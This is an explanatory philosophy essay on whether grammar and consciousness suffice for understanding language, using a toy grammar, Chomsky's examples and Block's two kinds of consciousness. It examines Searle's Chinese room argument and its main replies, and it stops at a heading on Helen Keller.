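# Is grammar enough for understanding language, and is consciousness needed?

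## Grammar, meaning, understanding and consciousness

A person who knows a language knows both how its words go together and what they mean. Ordinary speakers have both kinds of knowledge, so there is usually little reason to separate them. Philosophers and linguists separate them to ask whether a person or machine that could put words together correctly, but do nothing else, would understand what it produced. If it would not, something is missing, and people disagree about what. Many would say it lacks knowledge of what the words stand for. Some would add that it lacks consciousness, because they think a sentence can only mean something to a creature that has experiences.

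A small invented language shows how far the rules of combination go without help. It has four rules, in which the arrow means "rewrite as":

1. Sentence → NounPhrase + VerbPhrase
2. NounPhrase → the + Noun, *or* the + Adjective + Noun
3. VerbPhrase → Verb + NounPhrase
4. NounPhrase → NounPhrase + that + VerbPhrase

Its nouns are *torvel*, *dask* and *prinnet*, its verbs *glanks* and *vudes*, its adjectives *murly* and *ospid*. To make a sentence, start with the symbol "Sentence" and keep rewriting until only words remain:

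- Sentence
- NounPhrase + VerbPhrase (rule 1)
- the + Adjective + Noun + VerbPhrase (rule 2)
- the + murly + torvel + VerbPhrase (word list)
- the + murly + torvel + Verb + NounPhrase (rule 3)
- the + murly + torvel + glanks + NounPhrase (word list)
- the + murly + torvel + glanks + the + Noun (rule 2)
- the + murly + torvel + glanks + the + dask (word list)

Rules 1 to 3 generate 162 sentences (nine noun phrases × two verbs × nine noun phrases). Rule 4 can apply to its own output, so adding it allows infinitely many sentences, with no limit on their length.

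Somebody who has learned this much can do a surprising amount. They can reject "torvel the glanks dask". Told that the murly torvel glanks the dask, they can answer the question "What glanks the dask?" They can even spot an ambiguity: in "the torvel vudes the dask that glanks the prinnet that vudes the torvel", the last three words may describe what the prinnet does or what the dask does, because the rules allow two different derivations. But they have no idea whether a torvel is an animal or a tax, and nothing they could look at would tell them whether any of the sentences is true. (The example cheats a little. "The" and "that" are English words, and an English speaker already has a feel for what nouns and verbs do. A learner with no first language would get less out of it.)

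This learner has a grammar (the rules for combining the words of a language into well-formed sentences) but lacks a lexicon (the words a speaker knows and their meanings).

### "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously"

The rules above follow a pattern from Chomsky's *Syntactic Structures* (1957), the short book in which the linguist Noam Chomsky argued for studying grammar separately from meaning. His own fragment of English has six rules and derives "the man hit the ball". His best-known evidence is a pair of word strings:

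- Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
- Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

Chomsky wrote that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and its reversal, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", are both nonsense, yet any speaker of English recognises that only the first is grammatical. Speakers read the first aloud with the normal melody of a sentence and the second as a list, with a falling tone on every word. They also find the first easier to memorise. He added that a sentence can be bad English although its sense is clear, as with "the child seems sleeping", and that meaning gives no reason to prefer "the book seems interesting" to it. So defining "grammatical" in terms of "meaningful" would exclude some grammatical sentences and include some ungrammatical ones.

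By 1965 Chomsky had changed his mind about such examples and treated them as ungrammatical, reasoning that verbs and adjectives are marked for the kind of noun they accept ("admire" requires an animate subject, so "sincerity admires the boy" breaks a rule). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes*, most linguists still seem to hold the 1957 view that the sentences are grammatical and meaningless. The entry also sets out a case that they do have meanings, though absurd ones. "John dreamt that the number two is green" is an acceptable report of a dream, while "John dreamt that rides boy the on" is not English. If the whole report has a meaning, and gets it from the meanings of its parts, then "the number two is green" must have one too. Metaphor supports the same conclusion, since on a common account a listener works out what "the poem is pregnant" conveys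 by starting from its literal meaning.

If that is right, "Colorless green ideas" shows only that a well-formed sentence need not make sense, not that it can lack meaning altogether. The example of the invented language works however the dispute is settled. Readers of Chomsky's sentence know all five words, but the combination doesn't make sense. In the invented language the words combine properly, but "torvel" and "dask" mean nothing to the reader, which is much closer to the situation of a system that has only grammar.

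Chomsky also argued that any statistical model of English would have to rule out both of his two strings of words on the same grounds, since presumably neither had ever occurred in the language. *Furious sleeping continues*, a 2023 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, points out that fairly old-fashioned statistical methods refuted this in the late 1990s by telling the two strings apart. How much grammar a system can extract from patterns in text therefore has to be determined by experiment.

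### Competence and universal grammar

For Chomsky, a grammar is also a claim about what is in speakers' heads. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) he distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, what the speaker does with it. People break off or change plan halfway through a sentence, but this does not show that they don't know their language. Competence does not require awareness of the rules. Chomsky thought speakers could never become conscious of most of them, and philosophers dispute whether knowledge of that kind counts as mental. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Noam Chomsky* notes that he later replaced these terms with I-language and E-language, though the old ones remain in wide use.

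The term "universal grammar" causes more trouble, because Chomsky's modern use of it differs from what the name suggests. In *Symposium on Margaret Boden, Mind as Machine* (2007), a reply to a history of cognitive science, he uses it for the theory of the genetic component of the human language faculty, whatever that component turns out to be. He gives the example of his granddaughter, who picked out some of the noise around her as language and went on to acquire one, while her kitten, with the same experience, could not take even the first step. The name instead suggests a grammar that all languages share, and a person or machine that had it would seem to be most of the way to knowing every language. Older authors did use the phrase roughly like that, and Chomsky quotes some of them in 1965.

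In the same reply he suggests treating universal grammar as a mapping from the data a child hears to the state of knowledge the child ends up in. Put as a function:

universal grammar (what the child hears) = the grammar the child acquires

Universal grammar is a capacity to acquire the grammar of whatever language a child is exposed to, whether English or Turkish. Without exposure, the child acquires no grammar. A newborn has this capacity but speaks no language because, as Chomsky put it in 1965, the child still has to determine which of the humanly possible languages the people around it speak. A machine with universal grammar would therefore lack the grammar of a language as well as the meanings, not just the meanings. It would be able to acquire a grammar if somebody talked to it for a few years.

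Whether humans have an inborn endowment specific to language is a separate dispute. Dąbrowska (2015), in *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?*, calls the evidence for one very weak and notes that its supporters disagree about what it contains. Their estimates of the number of "parameters", the settings on which languages are supposed to differ, range from a few to figures that imply thousands. Part of the dispute is about what "universal grammar" means. Chomsky's 2007 position is that if the capacity turns out to be a mixture of general-purpose mechanisms, then that mixture *is* universal grammar. Dąbrowska replies to this style of argument that nobody denies a biological difference between a child and a rabbit, and that the question is whether the difference consists of knowledge about language in particular. The answer matters little for the question of understanding,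 since on either view the capacity comes before the grammar and the child must still learn the words.

### Two senses of "syntax"

Linguists often call grammar "syntax". Chomsky's 1957 book defines syntax as the study of how sentences are constructed in particular languages. The philosopher John Searle uses the term more broadly, for operating on symbols by their shape alone, as a computer program does. "Formal symbol manipulation" is a better name for this. Searle argued in 1980 that a man could answer notes in Chinese by following a program without understanding a word.

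Applying a grammar written as rewrite rules is one kind of formal symbol manipulation. In the torvel sentences, for example, nobody needs to know what a torvel is to apply rule 2. Most formal symbol manipulation, such as that done by a payroll program, has nothing to do with grammar. A program could even consist entirely of instructions like "if this string of characters arrives, send back that one". A long enough list of these could cover greetings, jokes, directions to the station and a good deal of general knowledge without mentioning a noun or a verb. It is therefore much easier to argue that *grammar* is not enough for understanding than to argue that *formal symbol manipulation* is not enough. A reader who sees "syntax" in both conclusions can easily mistake the first for the second.

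### What "understanding" may mean

*Some Models of Linguistic Understanding*, a philosophy paper, distinguishes at least six varieties of understanding. It separates the ability to understand from the episode of coming to understand and from the state that results. It also separates understanding what a sentence means from understanding what somebody says with it on a particular occasion. For example, a listener who hears "She left it there" without knowing who she is or what she left understands what the sentence means but not what the speaker said.

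For the relation between grammar, meaning and consciousness a coarser division is enough:

- **Correct use**: producing sentences that fit the occasion and responding properly to other people's.
- **Knowing what is said**: knowing what a sentence is about and what would make it true.
- **The experience of grasping**: what it is like when a sentence makes sense to the hearer, as opposed to passing by as noise.

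In a fluent speaker all three normally occur together. The student of the invented language can use a little of it correctly (they can answer "What glanks the dask?") but doesn't know what is being said. Knowing what is said involves what philosophers call intentionality, the property of being about something, as a thought about Paris is about Paris. Enough correct use may amount to knowing what is said, as some theories of meaning hold. Others deny this, and much of the argument over whether machines understand language depends on this question.

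### Two kinds of consciousness

Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, argued that philosophers and psychologists had been conflating two concepts of consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, such as what it is like to taste coffee or have a toothache. Block admits that he cannot define it without circularity and can only point to examples. A state is access-conscious, roughly, if its content is ready for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. He gives speech the least weight because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states.

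To distinguish access from experience, Block starts from blindsight. Some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex say that they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet guess well above chance when forced to choose between, say, a horizontal and a vertical line. He then imagines a patient who has learned to guess without being prompted, so that the thought "there is a horizontal line there" simply comes to mind. This "superblindsighter" would have access without experience, able to reason from the information and act on it but with no visual experience of the line. Block did not think that any such patient existed, only that the case was conceivable. His example of experience without access is someone deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been roaring outside for some time. On Block's account, that person was hearing the drill all along but could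 use the information only at noon. This description is open to doubt, because the information may have been available the whole time without being used, but the two concepts are clearly different.

Whether understanding requires access consciousness and whether it requires phenomenal consciousness are separate questions. If understanding a sentence means knowing what is said in a way that lets the hearer draw conclusions and act on them, then access consciousness is very nearly part of the definition, and the first question is not very interesting. The second is harder, since a system might have all the right information available and no experience. The experience of grasping a sentence does require phenomenal consciousness, because it is an experience.

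### The teacher who leaves out the words

In *Chinese Rooms and Linguistic Knowledge*, a post on his website, the philosopher Colin McGinn imagines that you hire someone to teach you Chinese. The teacher explains how to combine words into proper sentences and tells you which are nouns and which are verbs, but never says what any of them means. McGinn regards it as trivially true that you have not learned Chinese, and have at best learned its grammar. It is hard to disagree, since you are in the same position as the student of torvels and dasks.

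McGinn adds that consciousness would not help. This is also right, because the pupil in the example is an ordinary conscious person who still lacks the word meanings. McGinn mentions animals too, many of which are conscious but understand no human language. So grammar and consciousness together are not enough for understanding. McGinn does lean towards thinking that understanding requires consciousness, however. He does not rule out future machines that know a language, but he thinks they would at least need conscious perception to tie their thoughts to objects. This is a claim about grounding, a connection between words and things that does not depend on other words. On this view, consciousness is needed to acquire a lexicon in the first place. The post gives no argument for the claim, which fits poorly with McGinn's insistence that nobody knows what gives people their knowledge of word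 meanings.

A reader objected in the comments that Searle's case involves much more than grammar, since the man in the room converses intelligently, and that showing even this to be insufficient is not trivial. McGinn answered that the conversation adds nothing, because one can shuffle symbols into what looks like a conversation without knowing what they mean. The reader's argument is stronger. McGinn's own list of theories of word meaning includes "use theories", which hold that knowing what a word means is a matter of using it properly. If such a theory is true, a teacher who taught every proper use of every Chinese word would also have taught the meanings. The theory may be false, but the example of a pupil who learned only grammar does not refute it.

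Several cases suggest that grammar, meaning, understanding and consciousness can occur separately. In Searle's thought experiment, a man in a room has rules good enough to hold a conversation in Chinese but knows no Chinese. Helen Keller, deaf and blind from infancy, had experience but for years almost no words. Certain patients with brain damage can correct the grammar of sentences they do not understand, and ordinary native speakers have a grammar they cannot bring to mind. Two people may hear the same broadcast when only one of them knows the language. The brain of a patient under anaesthesia may still respond to speech while experience is absent or in doubt. A language model, a neural network trained to predict text, has more text than anyone could read, but it is disputed whether its words are connected to the things they stand for.

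## The Chinese room: conversation by rule without understanding

The student of torvels and dasks could answer a question or two in the invented language. John Searle (1932–2025), who taught philosophy at Berkeley, imagined someone who could answer any question in a real language without knowing a word of it. He was arguing against artificial intelligence researchers who said in the late 1970s that their programs understood English.

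### Schank's restaurant program

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used the example of programs by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story of this kind, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. In another, he is very pleased with the hamburger and leaves a large tip. Readers can tell whether he ate the hamburger, though neither story includes this, because they know what people do in restaurants. Schank's programs used a stored version of this knowledge, called a "script", to fill the gaps and print the answer a person would give.

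Searle had no objection to "weak AI", his term for using such programs as tools for studying the mind. Supporters of what he called "strong AI" also held that the programmed computer literally understands the story, and that its program explains how people understand stories.

The dispute depends on what it means to say that a program "literally" understands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Schank meant that his program could build a linked chain of causes representing what happened in the story, and by 2015 he held that no computer can understand what you tell it. If nobody had claimed more than the causal chain, there would have been little to argue about. Searle agreed that the question would not be worth discussing if programs understood only in the sense that an automatic door "understands" its photoelectric cell. But Allen Newell and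 Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, had written that computers have exactly the same kind of cognition as people, and Searle wanted to refute that claim.

### Inside the room

Searle tests a theory of mind by asking what it would be like if his own mind worked the way the theory describes. So he imagines doing the computer's job by hand:

1. Someone locks him in a room. He knows no Chinese and could not reliably tell Chinese writing from Japanese.
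2. People outside hand him a large batch of Chinese writing.
3. They hand him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. He understands the rules perfectly well, and they identify the symbols entirely by shape.
4. They hand him a third batch, with more English rules about which symbols to give back in response to which.
5. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch "a script", the second "a story" and the third "questions". They call the symbols he returns "answers" and the English rules "the program".

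The same people also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. Eventually he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody outside can tell his Chinese answers from a native speaker's. His answers are equally good in both languages, but he understands the English stories and nothing in the Chinese ones. With the Chinese he does just what the computer does, and the computer has nothing that he lacks. Searle concludes that Schank's computer understands nothing either. He does not think his example disproves the claim that such programs explain human understanding, only that nobody has given a reason to believe it.

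The idea of running a program by hand predates Searle. In 1948 Alan Turing described a "paper machine" for chess, written instructions that someone who had never heard of chess could follow to produce moves. Most people would probably agree that the opponent is playing a real game of chess, even though the operator doesn't know it. It is harder to say that understanding is taking place when the operator has none, and Searle's example relies on this difference.

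Robert Damper objected in 2001 that a program able to converse as the Chinese room does was science fiction, but language models now converse fluently. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls it tendentious to use a language with 1.3 billion native speakers as the example of something unintelligible. That criticism may be fair, but the argument works with any language the reader doesn't know.

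### The argument as numbered premises

Searle later turned the story into a short deduction, first in a 1984 book and then in an article for *Scientific American*, where Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, called the premises axioms. Reworded slightly, they are:

1. Computer programs are formal. They consist of rules for handling symbols by shape, whatever the symbols may stand for.
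2. Human minds have contents. A thought about the last election is about the last election.
3. Formal symbol manipulation does not by itself amount to having contents, and is not enough to produce them.
4. Therefore, programs do not by themselves amount to minds, and are not enough to produce them.

Searle claimed that a machine would not think merely because it ran the right program. He accepted that machines can think, since he thought people are biological machines, and he left open whether someone could build a thinking machine out of silicon.

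In the same issue of the magazine, Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, attributed 90 percent of the argument's weight to premise 3 and accused Searle of begging the question. Classical AI's research programme was a bet that the right manipulation of symbols, suitably connected to inputs and outputs, would produce the mental states that people have, so anyone who simply asserts premise 3 has assumed that the bet is lost.

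Searle defended premise 3 as, at one level, true by definition, and called it a logical truth. If so, the room only illustrates the premise and isn't evidence for it, and the difficulty moves to premise 1. The philosopher David Chalmers illustrated this difficulty with a parody, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. This argument fails because baking is a physical process that can produce something crumbly, even though the recipe itself isn't crumbly. A running program is likewise a physical process with causes and effects, unlike a program on a shelf.

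Searle replied that, according to strong AI, the material doesn't matter, and the same program could run on silicon, water pipes, or stones and a roll of toilet paper. Anything the material contributes therefore doesn't come from the program. This is a good reply to someone who thinks silicon is special, but it doesn't answer people who think that what matters is the pattern of cause and effect, which every running copy of the program shares whatever it is made of. To answer them, Searle needs the premise that no pattern of cause and effect is enough for content, and that premise is not true by definition.

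He did offer one argument that bears on it. Suppose the man in the room gets bored and decides to read the symbols as moves in a chess game, while a woman looking through the window reads them as stock-market predictions. Searle asks which meaning the system is "giving off". This is awkward for anyone who thinks that the shuffling alone fixes what the symbols mean. It is less awkward for those who think that meaning also depends on what the symbols are connected to, since nothing connects these ones to a chessboard. (It is also far from obvious that anyone could read a long conversation about hamburgers as a legal game of chess.)

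### The systems reply

The most common reply is that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system does. That system includes the man, the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols.

Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese, so the system wouldn't either.

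Some defenders then say that the man contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle replies that the two are very different: the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He adds that the only reason to believe the Chinese subsystem understands is that it gives the right answers, and whether right answers are enough is the question in dispute. He also argues that if understanding required only an input, an output and a program in between, his stomach would understand too.

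The argument from the memorising man is not valid, because something inside a person may be able to do what the person can't. In Jack Copeland's example, modules in our brains solve the tensor equations that let us catch a cricket ball, though few cricketers could solve one themselves. The computer scientist John McCarthy made a similar point in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), where he compared the man to Mr. Hyde and the process the man carries out in his head to Dr. Jekyll. Everybody agrees that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but McCarthy thought that the process might, if it met certain other conditions.

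Other critics developed this into the "virtual mind" reply, on which running the program creates a new mind, distinct from the man and from the system as a whole. David Cole suggests asking the room more personal questions in Chinese, such as "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers won't reflect Searle's height, breakfast or opinions, so if anybody understands the questions, it is somebody other than him. Cole is right about that, but his argument doesn't show that anybody understands them, since a character in a novel can also have a height and eat breakfast without understanding anything.

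It seems that Searle hasn't shown that the system fails to understand Chinese, and that his critics haven't shown that it understands. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) concludes from this that the man's failure to understand doesn't imply the system's failure, but that we still need to explain how a system could understand Chinese when the part that handles the symbols does not. Pointing to the whole system doesn't explain this.

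*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that the stalemate also persists because the replies dispute who understands without defining understanding, so Searle can always answer that whatever they have found isn't real understanding. This has some merit, since the answer depends on the definition. If understanding is correct use, the system understands, because the thought experiment stipulates correct use. If it means knowing what the Chinese story is about, the question is open. If it means the experience of grasping a sentence, few people would say a room has it.

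### The robot reply

The man in the room has never connected any of his symbols with a hamburger. One reply is to put the computer inside a robot, with a television camera to see and arms and legs to act. Its symbols would then be connected to the world, as a child's words are.

Searle first points out that this reply gives up strong AI, because it adds causal relations with the outside world to the program. Then he imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he gives out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and still doesn't understand any of the symbols.

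The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who helped develop the computational theory of mind, accepted in 1980 that running the right program is not enough for having beliefs. But he thought Searle had ruled out only one way of connecting symbols to the world, through a little man sitting in the robot's head. This fits a family of theories that became widespread in the philosophy of language at about the same time. On these theories, a state inside a creature or machine is about kiwis, roughly, because kiwis cause it in the right way. If so, it does not matter whether the man knows where his symbols come from, just as it does not matter that no cell in an optic nerve knows it is carrying information about a kiwi.

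Fred Dretske, who held a theory of this kind, added that natural selection or learning must have produced the connection. A machine that merely copied a creature with beliefs would therefore have no beliefs, though a machine that learned might. Tim Crane thought that if the man who had memorised the rules also started acting among Chinese people, he would soon work out what the symbols mean. That is plausible, but he would then be learning Chinese in the ordinary way, and his understanding would owe little to the program.

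This is probably the most successful of the replies, but its defenders agree with Searle that formal symbol manipulation alone doesn't supply understanding. They propose that grounding is what is missing. William Rapaport disagrees with both Searle and these defenders, and uses the case of Helen Keller to argue that more symbols can supply understanding. Those who accept the need for grounding must still ask whether it is enough. Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist who has defended Searle and argued for grounding, thinks it isn't. In 2012 he held that even a robot with grounded symbols would lack feeling, including the feeling of understanding.

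### The brain-simulator reply

Schank's programs did not work like a brain. Suppose a machine simulates every nerve firing in the brain of a native Chinese speaker who is reading a story and answering questions about it. If we deny that this machine understands the story, shouldn't we also deny that the Chinese speaker does?

Searle found this an odd thing for a supporter of strong AI to say, since the theory's attraction was that it could explain the mind without knowing how the brain works. In his answer, the man operates a huge set of water pipes instead of working with paper, with one connection for each synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. When symbols come in, he looks up which valves to turn, and eventually the answers come out. The man doesn't understand Chinese and, Searle says, neither do the pipes. The simulation, he argues, copies the order in which neurons fire but leaves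 out their power to produce mental states. A simulated rainstorm doesn't leave anybody drenched, and he sees no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything.

The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that Searle could say *he* didn't understand in the original story, but with the pipes, readers have to rely on their feeling that plumbing is not the kind of thing that understands. A visitor to an enormously enlarged brain would see only squirts of chemicals between cells, though, and might feel the same way about the brain.

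A harder case for Searle is a person whose neurons are replaced one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the old neurons did. In 1980 Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that Searle's view seems to imply that this person would go on talking just as before but would at some point stop meaning anything by it. Nobody would notice, and it is hard to see how the person could report the change. Searle can accept this strange result, but many people would take it as a reason to doubt his view.

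The comparison with rainstorms doesn't settle whether a computer program could understand language. A simulated storm isn't wet, but an artificial heart pumps blood, and a person with artificial legs walks. Chalmers explains the difference by saying that some properties depend only on how a thing is organised, so anything with the same organisation has them too. The dispute is about whether understanding is one of these properties, as pumping is.

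In 1990 Searle extended the argument to neural networks, in which many simple units work at once and no central processor steps through rules. He imagined a gym full of men who speak only English, each doing the job of one unit, and said that nobody in it would understand Chinese and that the gym would have no way to learn what the words mean. Churchland and Churchland answered that no neuron in their brains understands English either. They calculated that a faithful simulation would need at least 10<sup>14</sup> people, or the populations of more than 10,000 Earths, because a brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with about 10<sup>3</sup> connections each. They thought that if somebody did assemble these people and connect them correctly, the default assumption should be that the result would think.

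Searle had another reason to treat the gym like the room. A serial machine can compute anything a parallel machine can, so the man with the rule book could do the work of the whole gym. This is correct, and it would be decisive if understanding depended only on which answers a system computes, but the Churchlands believed that it also depends on how the system computes them. The disagreement matters for language models, which are neural networks but usually run on ordinary digital hardware.

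### Other people, and a very long list

You know that other people understand Chinese only by what they say and do. If a computer passes the same tests, it seems you should credit it with understanding too, to be consistent.

Searle answers this reply in one short paragraph. He says the problem is what he attributes to other people when he says they have mental states, not how he knows they have them. He argues that it can't be just computation and its output, because those can exist without the mental state. But his evidence for this is the Chinese room itself, so his answer will not persuade anyone who already rejects that argument.

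Critics also argue that, because natural selection works on behaviour, understanding gave our ancestors no advantage if a system without it can behave in exactly the same way. It is then unclear why understanding evolved. Searle could reply that understanding may simply be how brains produce the behaviour, even if there are other ways to produce it. Similarly, legs evolved because they move animals around, even though wheels can also move things.

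There is another argument that good conversation is not enough, and it does not depend on Searle's view of symbols. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), defended the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing that produces it. Two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation, he held, and still differ in this respect. He supported this with an imaginary machine. (Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had thought of something similar in 1956.)

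A conversation of limited length has a finite number of possible courses. Suppose that programmers with unlimited time write them all down and choose a sensible reply for each point in each one. A machine then only has to find the conversation so far in the list and type the reply next to it. It does no arithmetic, draws no inferences and has no stored facts about restaurants, but it would pass a conversational test of that length. Block concluded that the machine is not intelligent, because the programmers did all the thinking when they wrote the list.

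Nobody could build Block's machine. If the tester used only 1,000 words and every message were ten words long, there would be 10<sup>30</sup> possible opening messages, counting the nonsensical ones, which also need a reply. After three messages there would be 10<sup>90</sup> possible sequences, and the observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. But Block only needs the machine to be possible in principle, because he is arguing against the view that intelligence *consists in* the capacity for the right behaviour.

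Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. Arithmetic shows one way the behaviour might fall short. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* points out that a Chinese speaker can answer "What is four times thirty-seven?" for arbitrary numbers, so a room that passes for a Chinese speaker must be able to do the same. No finite list of answers is enough for this, so the room's rules would have to include a method for multiplying. Block can avoid the problem by limiting the test to an hour, say, since only so many digits fit into that time, but then his machine matches a speaker only for that long. The example is still a good reason not to treat an hour's conversation as proof of understanding.

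Block's and Searle's arguments are easy to confuse, but their conclusions differ. Block's conclusion allows that a program of the right kind would be intelligent. His machine with the list fails because looking things up is the wrong kind of processing. Searle thinks that no program is enough for understanding, whatever its inner workings. Someone who accepts Block's argument will want to know what is in the rule book before deciding whether the room understands.

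### The luminous room

Churchland and Churchland attacked premise 3 by constructing a bad argument with the same shape:

1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces by themselves do not amount to luminance and are not enough to produce it.
4. Therefore, electricity and magnetism do not amount to light and are not enough to produce it.

In "Could a Machine Think?", Paul and Patricia Churchland compare Searle's Chinese room to an argument a critic might have made shortly after 1864, when James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The critic describes a man in a dark room who pumps a magnet up and down. By Maxwell's theory this makes electromagnetic waves, so the critic says the room should be bright, but it is pitch-black. Maxwell was still right. The room is dark because the man is moving the magnet too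 slowly, by a factor of about 10<sup>15</sup>, for human eyes to detect the waves.

The Churchlands do not believe that Searle's room understands Chinese. They also expected classical AI to fail, because its programs were slow at tasks such as recognising objects and had trouble finding relevant stored knowledge. But they object that Searle looks into the room, sees nothing resembling understanding, and concludes that symbol manipulation could never amount to it, when nobody yet has a good theory of what understanding is.

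Searle replied that the cases are not parallel. The account of light is a causal story about physical waves, but formal symbols have no physical powers except to bring about the next step of the program, so later research has nothing to discover about them. If the Churchlands mean the hardware that runs the program, that does have physical powers, but supporters of strong AI regard the hardware as irrelevant. His reply returns to the earlier dispute about recipes and cakes, and it leaves out the organised process between the abstract symbols and the particular hardware.

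The luminous room shows that failing to see how one thing could amount to another is poor evidence that it doesn't. But it gives no reason to believe that symbol manipulation does amount to understanding. Maxwell's theory won acceptance because electromagnetic waves turned out to behave exactly like light, and nobody has shown anything comparable for meaning.

### Dennett's charge

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the Chinese room an "intuition pump" in 1980 and "clearly a fallacious and misleading argument" in 2013. One of his objections is that a man with a pencil would take absurdly long over each answer, and Dennett holds that a creature that thinks too slowly to look after itself is not practically intelligent. Steven Pinker agrees that speed affects our judgement, and compares the slow man to the slow magnet.

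Tim Maudlin, a philosopher who also criticised Searle, was not convinced by the point about speed. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we would not conclude that we had never understood our own languages. This seems right, because Searle's claim is about understanding, not speed of thought.

The wider charge, that the argument relies on an unreliable intuition, is harder to dismiss. Readers are confident that nothing in the room understands Chinese because they picture a man, a book and some baskets of paper. No ordinary book could hold the rules for an unrestricted conversation. The rules would have to track everything said so far, handle jokes and changes of subject, and draw on most of what an educated adult knows. Readers may be right that such an enormous system wouldn't understand Chinese either, but picturing a much smaller one doesn't establish that.

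Most philosophers share Searle's intuition. Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021), a blog post by a critic of the thought experiment, 67% held that the room doesn't understand Chinese and 18% that it does. One can agree about the room and still reject Searle's conclusion about programs, as the Churchlands do. The same post reports that 33% were functionalists about consciousness, meaning (roughly) that they think mental states depend on what they do and not on what they are made of. That is nearly twice the share who thought the room understands. Many functionalists probably think the problem is with this particular room.

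### Did Searle only show that grammar is not enough?

McGinn calls the argument "toothless" because he thinks it shows no more than his example of the language teacher does. The reader who objected in the comments thought it shows much more.

Searle's 1980 text supports the reader's view. The man in the room doesn't know Chinese grammar. His rules pair shapes with shapes and need not mention nouns or verbs. He can hold a conversation, but he might not be able to tell a well-formed Chinese sentence from a scrambled one. This makes him nearly the opposite of McGinn's pupil, who could tell them apart but couldn't hold a conversation.

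Searle also insists that the man's answers match a native speaker's. In answering the systems reply, he says that two systems could both pass the Turing test (Turing's proposal that a machine which can pass for human in written conversation counts as intelligent) although only one of them understands. McGinn, replying to a critic, correctly noted that Searle's argument allows a machine without understanding to pass the test and never relied on computers giving bad answers. It would be strange for Searle to emphasise the quality of the answers if his topic were grammar.

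McGinn's reading fits Searle's later work better. By 1984 the argument had a slogan, "Syntax is not sufficient for semantics," which Lee's *Searle* quotes from Searle's book of that year. Anyone who takes "syntax" in the linguist's sense will read this as a truism about grammar and word meanings. Searle made this worse in 1990 by calling the point rather obvious and his third premise true by definition.

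The truism that grammar doesn't supply word meanings can't refute strong AI, because nobody in Schank's position denied it. His programs relied on scripts containing information about restaurants. The substantial claim, that no program could produce understanding however well it conversed, would refute strong AI, but it is neither obvious nor true by definition. So McGinn's objection works against Searle's slogan but not against his thought experiment.

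### Where consciousness comes in

The 1980 article is about understanding and intentionality and mentions consciousness only in passing, but consciousness becomes more prominent in Searle's later work. In the 1984 passages that Lee excerpts, it comes first in a list of things that involve more than syntax. The 1990 article opens with the question of whether a machine could have conscious thoughts. By 2010 Searle was saying the argument had shown that running a program is not sufficient for consciousness or intentionality. He wasn't entirely consistent about this, since in an essay reprinted in Searle (2008) he says only that programs are formal and minds have "an intrinsic mental content".

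Searle linked understanding to consciousness because he came to hold that a state can be about something, in the full sense, only if it is at least potentially conscious. This view also shaped what he said about unconscious rules of grammar. Chalmers concluded from Searle's later writings that consciousness had been the real issue all along. The Stanford Encyclopedia more cautiously says that the original argument does not directly support the shift to consciousness. Someone could accept everything in the 1980 article and still think that understanding has nothing to do with experience.

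The numbered premises don't depend on consciousness, because they mention only formal symbols and mental contents. It is less clear whether the story does. Searle's evidence that the man understands no Chinese is that this seems to him "quite obvious", which looks like a report from introspection. If so, Searle is assuming that any understanding in the room would show up in the man's conscious mind. Dennett objects to this, accusing Searle of confusing the claim that you can't derive meaning from symbol manipulation with the claim that you can't derive *consciousness* of meaning from it. Larry Hauser similarly objects that the man might understand Chinese without realising it.

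Searle's argument does not need introspection, though. If someone asks the man in English what the Chinese story was about, he cannot say. If someone hands him a note in Chinese telling him that the door is unlocked, he will write a polite reply and stay where he is. The Chinese sentences do not affect what he believes about hamburgers or doors, or what he does about them. In Block's terms, he lacks access to what the sentences mean, and anyone can check this without asking what it is like to be him. But this tests only the man, and defenders of the systems reply will say that the test should be applied to the whole system.

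So the original argument does not require that understanding involve experience. It also could not have shown that it does, because the man in the room, like McGinn's pupil, is conscious the whole time. To show that understanding needs consciousness, we would have to take a system that has grounded words and uses them correctly, remove only its experience, and find that it no longer knows what it is saying.

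## Helen Keller: whether word meanings can be added by more symbols

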